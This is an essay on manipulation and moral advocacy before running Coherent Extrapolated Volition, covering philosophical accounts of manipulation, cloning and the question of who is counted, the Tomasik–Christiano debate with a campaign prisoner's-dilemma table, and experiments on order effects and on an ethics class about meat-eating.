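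If "bypassing reason" means avoiding thought altogether, the standard example is a subliminal message that makes you want a drink without your noticing it. Real campaigns hardly ever work this way. Guilt trips and nagging give the target something to think about, so they wouldn't count as manipulation under this definition. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. That covers many attempts to exploit people's biases, but not a teenager openly nagging her parents for a new phone. If any non-rational influence counted as manipulation, so would graphic warnings about smoking and many appeals to the Golden Rule.

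Massimo Renzo's account avoids some of these difficulties. He thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to reason instead of bypassing it, by deliberately interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This fits a forged film well, because the viewers may reason sensibly from what they see, and the forger depends on their doing so. Critics can still ask which reasons matter, since moral reasons and reasons of self-interest often conflict.

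On a trickery account, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a belief is faulty if it is false, attention is faulty if it focuses too much on something less relevant, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account and says it avoids counterexamples that seriously weakened its rivals, but argues that it still fails. One common objection is that peer pressure and nagging needn't involve any trick.

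Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether to judge persuaders by their own standards or by an objective one. Suppose a preacher sincerely believes that anyone who interferes with nature will go to hell, and frightens thousands of people into leaving wild animals alone. He has tricked nobody by his own standards. But if hell doesn't exist, he has tricked them by the objective standard, because he has given them false beliefs and misplaced fear. The objective standard would be easier for an AI to apply, because it could examine the listeners' beliefs directly instead of having to reconstruct the mind of a preacher who might have died decades earlier.

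Pressure accounts explain the cases that trickery accounts miss. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to keep on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, so this isn't coercion, but the doctor hasn't persuaded the patient by argument either. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation, since a forger manipulates people without pressuring them.

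The obvious solution is to count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. Joel Rudinow did roughly this in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Critics object that such definitions don't explain what the two have in common. That is a fair criticism of a philosophical theory, but an AI could work from a list of suspect methods without knowing what unites them. A bigger problem for the AI is that manipulation may have no clear boundary. Shlomo Cohen argues that influences lie on a continuum from clearly manipulative to clearly innocent. If he is right, the AI would have to partly discount many influences, and the programmers or humanity would have to decide by how much.

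### Five ways to change a population

Publishing a sound argument is the easiest case, and the AI should count its effects. The campaigner writes an accurate article explaining how many wild animals die soon after birth and why this matters. Her readers know what she is doing and can answer her, so the article passes Christman's original test and every account of manipulation above. The main worry is that an accurate article can still manipulate readers by leaving facts out. The AI would supply those facts, though order effects might remain.

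Teaching reasoning skills seems even safer, because it strengthens the abilities Christman's test depends on. A student who learns to spot bad arguments can spot her teacher's too. But a teacher can choose which skills to teach with an outcome in mind. A course on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, would probably make students more willing to intervene in nature, while a course on how badly people predict the effects of their interventions would make them less willing. Both courses might be accurate and useful, and the AI should count what they taught. It should also teach each group of simulated students what the other group learned.

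Next, suppose the campaigner makes a truthful film about a brood of ducklings, most of which die within a week, and the audience cries. Under most accounts of manipulation, the film isn't manipulative merely because it works through emotion. Grief is a fitting response to the ducklings' deaths, and if most wild ducklings die young, the choice of brood isn't misleading. Under Noggle's account, the film would become manipulative if the director presented a rare and gruesome death as typical, even if every frame was genuine.

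Presentation can also matter when the facts stay the same. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A narrator who says that nine ducklings in ten die may likewise affect an audience differently from one who says that one in ten lives. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't take care that it helps people see the reasons. By that definition, the campaigner is manipulative if she tests both lines and chooses between them only by which raises more money. The AI can correct for most of this effect by describing the facts both ways and showing the audience an equally good film about what wild animals enjoy. If people are still concerned after that, it should count their concern.

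A deceptive campaign can be hard to judge. Suppose the film is a forgery and Maria believed it. When the AI tells her simulated self the truth, her concern may disappear. It may also survive, because after seeing the film she made friends in the movement, read serious books and found reasons that don't depend on the film. The surviving concern fails Christman's original test, since she would have resisted if she had known about the forgery while it was changing her mind. It may well pass his later test, since she still regards the concern as her own even though she is angry about the film.

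If the AI discounts Maria's concern, it stops the forger from gaining by the lie, but it also overrules a woman who knows the truth and can give reasons for her concern. It seems better to discount only the concern she couldn't defend after learning of the forgery. This lets dishonest campaigners keep some of their gains, which is a real drawback.

Raising many children in a creed is a different case. A couple in a sect that holds wild nature sacred have nine children, who hear no other view until they are adults. Christman's original test gives no clear answer here, because a three-year-old has no settled outlook from which to resist the upbringing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy treats young children as not yet autonomous, so others may make decisions for them. Parents can't avoid shaping their children, but as with Jones on the subway, this doesn't excuse everything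 they might do on purpose.

In his later work, Mele held that a person is compelled to have an attitude if, among other conditions, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and as a result can't in practice shed it. Weimer explains that these include the capacities to assess and revise one's values. By this standard, an upbringing that leaves the nine children unable to question their creed as adults would seem to compel them to hold it. But many decent people also acquired their horror of cruelty before they could assess it, and can't shed it. Whether Mele's account treats the two cases alike depends on how much capacity for control a small child has that could be bypassed.

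The children's adult reflection is therefore a better guide. CEV can simulate each child as an adult who meets people outside the sect, hears other views and lives for a long time among friends who don't share the creed. If that adult still holds the creed, the AI has no more reason to discount it than to discount a horror of cruelty. If the AI discarded values merely because parents taught them, most people would lose a large part of their values.

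### Changing who is counted

The nine children also add nine people to the count, whatever they come to believe. Tomasik's three examples of influences that nobody would undo (birth rates, natural selection and the asteroid) likewise changed how many minds of each sort there are, whereas a persuader changes the minds of people who already exist. One could therefore leave all three alone and still want the AI to undo a deceptive campaign.

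Rudinow has an example that separates the two kinds of influence. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to hospital and asks the staff to admit him. The psychiatrist realizes he is pretending, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him. The man influenced the officer by deceiving him and the psychiatrist by exploiting the rules. The political scientist William Riker studied tactics of the second kind, such as gerrymandering, and called them "heresthetic".

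By making a trillion copies of himself, Dr. Evil does to the AI what the man does to the psychiatrist. If the AI's rules give every mind equal weight, it has to count the copies even if it knows exactly what he did. Testing how people acquired their values doesn't exclude the copies. Nobody deceived or pressured them, and if Dr. Evil came by his values freely, his copies presumably have the same claim to those values. An AI that discounts views based on how people came to hold them therefore needs a separate rule about who counts.

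If the AI extrapolates people from before a cloning race began, those people could forbid cloning altogether, as well as give clones less weight. In the discussion below Tomasik's critique, one participant asked where the values behind such a ban would come from, and suspected the programmers. The contributor who had suggested the ban replied that the values would come from the extrapolated people. This largely answers the question, but if the race starts before launch, somebody must tell the AI to use an earlier population, and that person chooses the date.

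Using an earlier date does less damage if it applies only to the list of people whose views count. The AI could take the list from before the race and everyone's views from launch day. It would then count Maria's change of heart but not Dr. Evil's copies. A strict list would also exclude babies born in the meantime, who have done nothing wrong and will have to live with the result. The AI could add them and still leave out the copies. Someone can make any number of copies of himself, each certain to start with his opinions, whereas a child takes years to raise and may grow up to disagree with her parents.

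Birth rates can still change the count a great deal over time. Suppose 1% of people belong to the nature-worshipping sect. Its couples each have four children, who all stay in the sect, while other couples have two. The sect doubles in each generation, so its share is about 14% after four generations and about 56% after seven. If half the children leave in each generation, the sect doesn't grow. Its eventual influence depends largely on whether children are free to leave. A government could limit that influence by protecting their freedom to leave, without giving the sect's children less weight than anyone else's.

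Killing people also changes whose wishes are counted. If a government murders a million opponents before launch, an AI that considers only the people still alive will leave out the victims' wishes. It could instead estimate what the victims would have wanted and include that. This would not require it to include the dinosaurs as well, because nobody killed them to silence them.

A campaigner could also change who is counted by persuading the programmers. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes that they extrapolate only a small number of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners. The essay defends this as insurance, since a programmer's first attempt at extrapolation may be poor and would do less harm if it began from refined values. It concedes that one person or ideology might come to influence everyone in such a small group. A campaigner could then concentrate on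 a few laureates and ignore everyone else. One reader suggested choosing a smaller group by lottery. If the draw took place on launch day, the campaigner wouldn't know whom to target and would have to campaign among the whole population.

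## Advocacy as a contest between people with different values

A campaign can be honest with everyone it reaches and still wrong people it never tried to reach. If the campaigner for wild animals wins over ten people with open arguments, those who value untouched nature have ten fewer supporters, and the AI may change landscapes they wanted left alone. CEV was meant to give their wishes the same weight as hers. They may feel that she has taken something from them.

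Tomasik and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2013, mainly about whether altruistic people should spend their time and money on moral advocacy, the organised effort to spread particular values. Their arguments are also relevant to this complaint.

### Tomasik's case for spreading values

Tomasik recommends spreading concern for wild animals whether or not anyone runs CEV. He expects politics, economics and natural selection to determine who controls advanced AI. He can't imagine the US military choosing CEV over something that would preserve American dominance, and he expects a company to give its AI the values of whoever runs the project. Those people will get their values partly from friends, popular media and the philosophy of their day, so a movement can influence them indirectly. He would first recruit people who are already sympathetic, such as students of environmental ethics, and approach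 the powerful later.

A supporter of CEV might say that Tomasik should campaign for CEV instead. Tomasik compares this to campaigning for democracy or free speech, which are good causes that many other people already support. Someone with an unusual cause can achieve more by promoting it.

He also gave a numerical version of the argument. Suppose N people have an equal chance of deciding what the future looks like, U of them share your values, and humanity has a probability P of surviving to colonise space. If futures designed by anyone else are worth almost nothing to you, the future's expected value to you is proportional to

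P × U/N

A 1% rise in P and a 1% rise in U are equally good for you. But if you have only 5,000 supporters, a 1% rise in U takes 50 converts. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, but might increase the number of supporters of a rare view by 1%, 5% or 10%. The advantage shrinks as a movement grows. With 50 million supporters, 50,000 converts add only 0.1%.

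Raising P and raising U both improve your prospects, but they affect other people very differently. Almost everyone benefits if P rises, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive. If U rises while N stays the same, you gain because somebody else's chance of deciding the future has fallen.

Converts affect the result of CEV even though it isn't a simple head count, and each one may be a supporter that another cause has lost.

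### Christiano's case against it

*Against moral advocacy* (Christiano, 2013) considers attempts to make people care more about animals, God or their ancestors, in the hope of eventually changing how society uses its resources. Christiano thinks it far-fetched that anyone could change long-term values in this way, but his main claim is that doing so wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

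*Considerations for growing the pie*, a LessWrong post on whether to increase what everyone has or your friends' share of it, quotes Christiano's reasoning at length. The argument from cooperation goes roughly as follows:

1. People with different values can each use their resources to make the pie bigger or to get a bigger slice.
2. All of them would much prefer a world in which everyone makes the pie bigger to one in which everyone fights over slices.
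3. Someone who didn't know which slice would be hers would therefore want everyone to work on the pie, because she could expect to share in the gains.
4. Once she knows her slice, she may do better by grabbing more. But the others face the same choice, and if they reason as she does, they will grab too.

The last step is the most controversial. Christiano supports it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. If the other player is a perfect copy of you, made a few seconds ago, it will almost certainly do whatever you do, so betraying it seems foolish. Christiano asks how long the copy would have to live independently before betrayal made sense. He would often cooperate even without any realistic hope that the other side would cooperate in return, and he thinks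 the same reasoning may apply even more strongly to groups.

His other argument doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Where his values would still differ from other people's after everyone had reflected, he is strongly inclined to give some weight to theirs. So if a campaign gave his values more influence over the future by reducing the influence of theirs, he would count their loss against it. He adds that, in practice, people are more willing to help with a cause they think is good than with an attempt "to distort the values of the future at their expense".

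In his critique of CEV, Tomasik doubted the argument from cooperation. He could "almost guarantee" that the other people trying to shape the future wouldn't suddenly join him if he began working towards CEV. This objection is strong because Christiano's copy example relies on the copy thinking exactly as you do, and a campaigner's opponents mostly don't think as the campaigner does. For example, a church that has sent out missionaries for centuries doesn't decide whether to continue by asking how a utilitarian writer would reason.

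This objection doesn't undermine Christiano's concern for other people's considered values, but only people who share that concern will find it persuasive. Tomasik didn't share it at the time. He wanted an extrapolation of his own values, and objected to including people who would spread life throughout the universe regardless of suffering.

A reader of *Considerations for growing the pie* worried that the people who do best in practice encourage everyone else to enlarge the pie while they arrange to take it. He preferred to rely on rules that make this impossible, such as free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the developers who helped build it. According to the post itself, it may be right to devote some resources to claiming your own share, and you should probably at least respond in kind to what others do.

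### Two groups and a costly campaign

In an invented example, one group wants the AI to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and another wants it to leave nature alone. If neither campaigns before launch, the AI finds a compromise worth 10 to each group. A group that campaigns loses 2 from the effort but takes 3 from the other group.

| Who campaigns | Animal advocates get | Nature lovers get |
|---|---|---|
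| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Only the animal advocates | 11 | 7 |
| Only the nature lovers | 7 | 11 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

If the nature lovers hold back, the animal advocates get 11 by campaigning rather than 10, and if the nature lovers campaign, they get 8 rather than 7. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each group does better to campaign whatever the other does, but they get 8 each if both campaign and 10 each if neither does.

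The dilemma arises whenever a campaign takes more from the other side than it costs. If campaigns cost 4 instead of 2, a lone campaigner would get 9, so neither side would campaign. If they became cheaper, for example because AI systems did the persuading, the temptation to campaign would grow.

When both groups campaign, the two transfers cancel out, so the AI might reach the same compromise as it would have without the campaigns. By the changed-output test, the two campaigns together have then not rigged the outcome, though either one alone would have.

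The nature lovers have the strongest complaint when they don't campaign and the advocates do, because they lose 3 by trusting the other side. If both sides campaign, it is hard to see how the advocates have wronged the nature lovers.

Hardly anyone is holding back. Churches, political parties and advertisers were spreading values long before anybody proposed CEV, and most of them have never heard of it. The campaigner can say that she is already in the bottom row of the table, and that if she stops, her side will get 7 instead of 8. This is a good answer to the charge that she is betraying people who trusted her, but it doesn't explain why she should settle for 8 when an agreement could give both sides 10.

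### Agreements to stop

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses a version of such an agreement that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2008. Charities for and against gun control could cancel some of their opposing spending and give the money to a cause both support, such as aid to poor countries. In the two-group example, the groups would call off their campaigns and each keep the 2 they would have spent.

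Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that did this, and offers several explanations. Each side may think its money is more effective, or may not want to admit that it is less effective. The two sides' work may not cancel exactly, since an organisation that campaigns for abortion rights may also provide medical services. People may also donate mainly to show which side they are on.

Another problem with a truce before CEV is that it would favour whoever is ahead when it begins. The two groups in the table start out equal, but in reality almost nobody campaigns for wild animals, while many organisations work to preserve wilderness. Tomasik expected concern for animals to grow, so he would not have accepted an early compromise for small concessions. He compares this to founders of a young company deciding whether to sell now or wait for a better price.

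The AI could instead find a compromise after the campaigns are over. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first AI, with an equal chance of winning. Victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, so each can expect 50 on average. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species, while the welfarists may be willing to start with insects that the larger animals don't need. If they agree to remove the 60% of suffering wild animals that matter least to the ecologists, the result could be worth 60 to each side.

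Bargaining is much better than fighting, but it doesn't remove the reason to campaign. Tomasik thinks bargains inevitably reflect each side's power. Under CEV, a side's power would depend on how many people it had persuaded and how strongly they felt. If the groups know that bargaining is coming, each will want more supporters before it starts.

Facing the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly may help people cooperate, because they can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, successful strategies were simple. They cooperated first, reciprocated both cooperation and betrayal, and didn't aim to outscore the other player. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering start by helping other groups, and withdraw that help for a while if the others don't reciprocate.

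The truce is harder to keep close to a launch date that everybody knows. A group that breaks it on the last day faces no punishment, because the AI will have built its models before anyone can respond. If each side expects the other to cheat on the last day, it has less reason to keep the truce the day before. An uncertain launch date would help preserve the truce, since no one could be sure which day was the last.

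### When the other side welcomes the argument

The table assumes that whatever one group gains from persuasion, the other loses. Suppose that each campaign also contains arguments that both groups would, on reflection, be glad to have heard, and that hearing them is worth 2 to each group. A lone campaigner then gets 13 and its rival 9. If both campaign, each gets 12, which is more than the 10 each would get if both stayed silent. Both groups still have a reason to campaign, but the situation stops being a prisoner's dilemma once each campaign's arguments are worth more than 1 to each group.

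There may also be no transfer, if the 3 comes from people who would have changed sides during extrapolation anyway. The result without a campaign would then have been 13 and 7 rather than 10 and 10, and the advocates would have spent 2 without taking anything from the nature lovers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little moral convergence, but they note that much apparent moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. In such cases, a campaign's opponents would lose little from it after reflection.

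Tomasik discusses someone trying to convince people that the death penalty is wrong. If her arguments are good, she is not only moving supporters from one side to the other but also making people better informed, which most of them should want. This depends on her methods. Tomasik counts evidence, logic and clear thought experiments as legitimate, and deceptive images, ominous music and smears as underhanded. People at a college seminar are glad to hear each other's arguments, but two lobby groups that rely on underhanded methods would both do better to cancel some of their work and give the money to something else.

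Tomasik resisted Christiano's arguments at first, but came to think that he had underestimated the strategic value of compromise. He still defended helping people discover what they really care about, and said that they should welcome it. He objected to purely self-promotional campaigning because it uses up resources that could go to projects benefiting both sides. In his update to the critique of CEV, he was also more sympathetic to CEV's spirit. He still didn't expect anyone to implement it in pure form and still worried about its conclusions, but he wrote that cooperation means giving up some of what you want so that you don't end up with nothing.

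Tomasik illustrates a difficulty with his distinction using Farmer Joe, who supports slavery and doesn't want anybody to change his mind. He concludes that persuading Joe, even with purely intellectual arguments, would technically harm him, because Joe regards all persuasion on the subject as underhanded and what counts as legitimate is "in the eye of the hearer". Tomasik suggests that opponents of slavery could offer Joe something in return for listening, such as a couple of extra shirts.

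Joe's complaint is much weaker if CEV will be run, because the AI would extrapolate his wishes even if he refused to listen to the arguments. If the extrapolated Joe would be glad to have heard them, presenting them to him now doesn't undermine the wishes that CEV was meant to consult.

The two-player table also leaves out the people Joe would enslave, who have more at stake than he does and whose volitions the AI must extrapolate too. It leaves out wild animals as well, which also have a lot at stake but whose volitions the AI might not extrapolate at all. Animals can't campaign or join a truce. An agreement that seems fair to both groups of humans may be terrible for them, so their advocates have a reason to keep arguing even when everyone else would prefer them to stop.

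### Separating reflection from promotion

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Tobias Baumann replies to Christiano that values are hardly ever exact opposites (nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare), so one side's gain is rarely equal to the other's loss. He says many people would disagree with a campaign to widen moral concern but wouldn't see it as much of a harm to their own values, especially if others would otherwise become more selfish. He adds that in ordinary politics, people campaign for whatever they believe in and their representatives compromise later. He admits that this isn't ideal but thinks it works reasonably well.

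He also separates two effects of advocacy. One is to give people arguments on both sides and lead them towards the view they would hold after reflection. The other is simply to promote the advocate's values, and only this effect is a problem for cooperation. He adds that even promotion can do some good, because people reflect better if they have several plausible views to choose from.

The division is useful, but it assumes that people already have a settled view that reflection would reveal. Baumann himself says that the values people endorse after reflecting often depend on which values they encountered first, or on the beliefs of people they respect. Even an advocate who presents both sides may therefore gain by reaching her listeners first.

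A reader replied that promoting concern for animals isn't harmless to everyone, because people who care about animals will spend less on helping humans. He proposed encouraging reflection instead. An advocate could write "Arguments for and against" a view rather than "Why you should" accept it, and sincerely ask readers what she had missed. People with other values would trust her more, since they could see that she wasn't hiding the case against her view. But he didn't think this was right in every situation, and wouldn't have asked a black person in the nineteenth century, for example, to write carefully balanced arguments about racism.

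Advocates should also consider that they may be wrong. Suppose the campaigner has thought about her values more carefully than 99.9% of people. About eight million others have thought at least as carefully, and many of them disagree with her. This is a reason not to spend her ten years winning as many converts as possible. It is a much weaker reason not to publish her arguments, because people who can judge an argument well may benefit from it even if its conclusion is false. *The Philosopher as Moral Activist* (2020) proposes that philosophers weigh their confidence in an idea against what would follow from publishing it if they are right and if they are wrong. If an AI may act on her view permanently, the consequences of being wrong are very large.

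If an advocate means to use only rational argument, her opponents may ask why she can't leave the arguing to the AI. They may suspect that her argument works only on people as they are now, and not on their extrapolated selves. Her best answer is that the AI may not work as promised, or may not put the argument to anyone.

### Preparing people to reflect

An advocate could try to improve how people will reflect without telling them what to conclude. This would frustrate her if she wanted a particular result, but people with other values would have less reason to oppose her.

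Christiano has also written about how competition can contaminate deliberation. While each convert brings a group more power, its members have a reason to ask whether an argument will persuade people before asking whether it is sound. One remedy is to settle each group's influence before the argument starts. In the two-group example, a campaign would then take 0 from the other side instead of 3. A group that campaigned only to gain influence would lose the 2 it spent, so the only reason left to argue would be that the argument itself was worthwhile.

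For CEV, this would mean separating a person's influence from her opinions. If Maria changed her mind about wild animals after the shares were fixed, her influence would stay with the nature lovers, even though they no longer represented her views. If her influence moved with her, both groups would again have a reason to try to win her over. CEV gives each person equal weight, which avoids the first problem but not the second. The designers could fix the shares for several years, so that people could argue without affecting anyone's power, and then let each person's weight follow her own views. But groups would then compete to persuade people just before the period ended.

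In the Forethought essay *Viatopia*, William MacAskill considers what society should prepare for when it doesn't know its destination. He defines viatopia as an intermediate state from which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open, and people lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground to look around.

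MacAskill contrasts this with planning a perfect society, which people have repeatedly done badly, and with solving the most urgent problem of the moment, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. He borrows the idea of primary goods from the philosopher John Rawls, who meant things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A whole society might similarly want material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and very little risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds several conditions that would help it to choose well:

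- many different futures remain possible;
- people are able to reflect on their values and want to do so;
- better arguments tend to win over time;
- decisions help people to achieve as much as possible of what they value;
- the arrangement is stable enough that no one can easily overturn it.

Working towards these conditions is a plausible alternative to campaigning for particular values, although the essay isn't about persuasion before CEV and MacAskill calls his list provisional. For example, the animal advocates and the nature lovers could both support a public archive of accurate ecological research, even though each side hopes it will vindicate them. They could also pay for debates in which each side chooses its own speakers. Both could agree to these projects partly because neither could be sure of benefiting.

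Preparation of this kind might not have to be perfect if good decision-making tends to spread and correct itself. A society that reasons fairly well may notice that it ignores certain evidence, fix the problem and become better at noticing the next one. Its neighbours may then copy its methods because they work. If so, good decision-making has a basin of attraction, a range of starting points that all lead to the same place, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Early persuaders would only need to get society into the basin, and small mistakes in what they taught would disappear over time.

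Other ways of thinking can also spread and correct themselves. A sect might teach its members to report their doubts to an elder, who dispels them. Members who drift from the creed then return to it, which helps the sect survive and grow. To the members, this looks like correcting errors. So a way of thinking that maintains itself doesn't necessarily lead anywhere good, and people may disagree about which basin they are in.

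### Whose idea of good reasoning?

Even someone who teaches only "better reasoning" has to decide what better reasoning is, and that decision can favour one side.

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to care hardly more about a very large number of victims than about a small one. Some utilitarians regard it as a bias and expect that people who overcame it would come much closer to agreeing with them. A course that taught people to multiply the badness of one animal's death by the number of deaths would greatly help the campaigner, because there are so many wild animals. But a nature lover may reject the multiplication deliberately. She may think that a meadow with twice as many insects isn't twice as tragic, and that anyone who thinks it is has misunderstood what a meadow is. A course that marks her answer as a mistake favors the campaigner, even if it never mentions wild animals.

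People also disagree about what counts as consistent. Baumann notes that most people feel compassion for dogs and cats but do nothing for farm animals, and says that concern for suffering achieves much only if it covers every being that can suffer. Someone else may think we owe more to animals who live with us, just as we owe more to our own children. Whether that person is inconsistent depends on a moral view about special relationships, so no one can teach consistency here without taking a side.

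Reflection suits some people better than others. *Effective altruism in a non ideal world* observes that careful utilitarian reasoning helps motivate people who are already cosmopolitan and are able and willing to engage with complicated, ambiguous arguments. Others may trust a tradition, a religious text or the judgement of their elders. Preparing them to reflect may mean asking them to trust these less, which they could reasonably see as an attempt to convert them. MacAskill's condition that better arguments should win has the same problem, because people who trust revelation and people who trust only evidence will often disagree about which argument is better.

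Keeping options open isn't neutral either. If someone believes that any large intervention in nature would be a desecration, they will think a society that keeps the possibility available has already failed to protect what matters. Someone who thinks that wild animals are suffering terribly now will object that every year spent reflecting allows pain that could have been prevented.

Even given these objections, some kinds of preparation are less partisan than others. Banning threats, exposing forged evidence and making research available to everyone require far fewer assumptions than teaching a course in utilitarian arithmetic. One way to choose between proposals is to ask, as Yudkowsky suggests, what you would advise your opponents to do in your place. The nature lovers would probably advise the animal advocates to publish their data and answer criticism, but not to teach the whole population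 that scope insensitivity is an error.

Some people will object to even the most modest preparations. Parents in the sect that worships nature may not want anyone to tell their children that they are free to leave, and they will be right that the sect could lose many members as a result. But they can't claim an equal say for themselves in CEV while denying their children the chance to find out what they would want.

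## Experiments on whether persuasion survives reflection

No experiment can run CEV, because nobody has fully specified the extrapolation or built an AI that could carry it out. But researchers can test whether a view that people acquired earlier persists when they learn more, reason for longer or deliberate together. The better such views survive ordinary reflection, the more likely a campaign for wild animals would be to affect an extrapolation years later, and the more reason its critics would have to object.

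### What an experiment can test

An ideal experiment would expose a random half of its participants to a campaign. Some months later, the researchers would give everyone the same arguments on both sides, plenty of time, and the chance to discuss them. Suppose support for helping wild animals is 20 percentage points higher in the campaign group before this stage and 5 points higher after it. Then a quarter of the campaign's effect has survived reflection. If the difference vanishes, the campaign affected only how soon people reached their view.

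Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this design. Some influenced people's judgments and asked them to reflect straight away, while others checked later whether the effect had lasted. Political scientists have also gathered people to deliberate about disagreements that the researchers hadn't created.

Checking people's opinions later is a poor substitute for asking them to reflect. Someone whose support for wild animals fades over a year may have forgotten the arguments without rejecting them. An AI that extrapolated her volition would remind her of them, and her support might come back. Someone else may keep an opinion for a year only because she never thinks about it, and would drop it at the first serious objection.

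Even the ideal experiment would be weak evidence about CEV. Its participants would reflect for hours or weeks, with ordinary memories, and most would go home to the same families and newspapers. CEV would give them far more knowledge and time, and would make them more like the people they wish they were, which no experimenter can do. A short trend also may not continue. Even if reflection halved a campaign's effect every week, leaving about 6% after four weeks, people could still settle on a view different from their original one, or the effect could grow again as they built other beliefs on the one the campaign gave them.

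### Philosophers and the order of cases

Marcello objected that an extrapolation might depend on the order in which a person hears the arguments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) studied a small version of this problem. They gave hypothetical moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. The order changed judgments in every group, and it affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else.

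Their best-known cases come from the trolley problem. In one version, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. People usually judge pushing the hiker more harshly than flipping the switch.

For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a later experiment to look for conditions that would shrink the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 academics from other fields. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). On average, they gave Switch 3.2 when it came first but 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar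 case. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants, chosen at random, to reflect before answering. They asked them to consider arguments on both sides, different versions of each case and different ways of describing it, and made them wait at least 15 seconds. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection changed their answers, since 39% of them rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But the order of the cases affected them just as much as the others.

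Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, and those who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The gap was smaller among the other philosophers, at 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

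The same participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, 800 people would die without action. A safe programme would save 200 of them, while a risky one had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 32% did when the same numbers were given as lives saved. Academics from other fields showed a similar gap, and reflection again made no detectable difference.

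The evidence about general principles is less consistent. In the 2012 experiment, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the view that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In the later experiment the figures were 59% and 62%, with no detectable difference, but too few participants matched the original conditions for a proper comparison. If principles are steadier than judgments about cases, an AI could reduce order effects by giving people's principles more weight. But this would favour people who reason from principles over those who reason from cases.

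A campaigner could use order effects by starting with a case people feel strongly about. Suppose she asks an audience about a dog starving in a ditch before asking about a starving fox. If order affects judgments about the fox as it does judgments about Switch, the audience will probably take the fox's suffering more seriously than if she had asked about the fox first.

This doesn't show that such a judgment would survive an extrapolation. The experiments measured effects that appeared within minutes, and nobody checked ten years later whether they had lasted. Each participant also saw only one order, whereas an AI could run a model of the same person through both, show her the two answers and ask which she would keep. Having people think for 98 seconds is a poor test of which answer she would choose.

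The results make it risky to assume that people will correct a bias once they know about it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by them, and were still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would stop being swayed. They suggest that training with feedback, support from other people, or changes to how choices are presented might work better than telling people to reflect. An AI that only told people about order effects could leave much of the bias uncorrected.

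### A class on eating meat

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, by Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, reports an experiment at the University of California, Riverside, that was much closer to a real campaign about animals. The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to spend a week studying either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity.

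Students in the meat group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong. They could also watch an eleven-minute advocacy video with footage of factory farms. They then discussed the subject for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of the charity group. In total, 1,032 students responded.

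They also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. The share of the meat group's purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards, while the charity group's share stayed at 52%. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, a report on an early presentation of the results, the researchers saw no sign of a rebound during the two months they monitored.

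Before the experiment, Peter Singer, a prominent advocate of vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat. The third researcher, Eric Schwitzgebel, expected no detectable change, partly because philosophy professors condemn meat-eating more than other professors do but report eating meat at about the same rate. Schwitzgebel's prediction makes the finding harder to dismiss as the work of enthusiasts.

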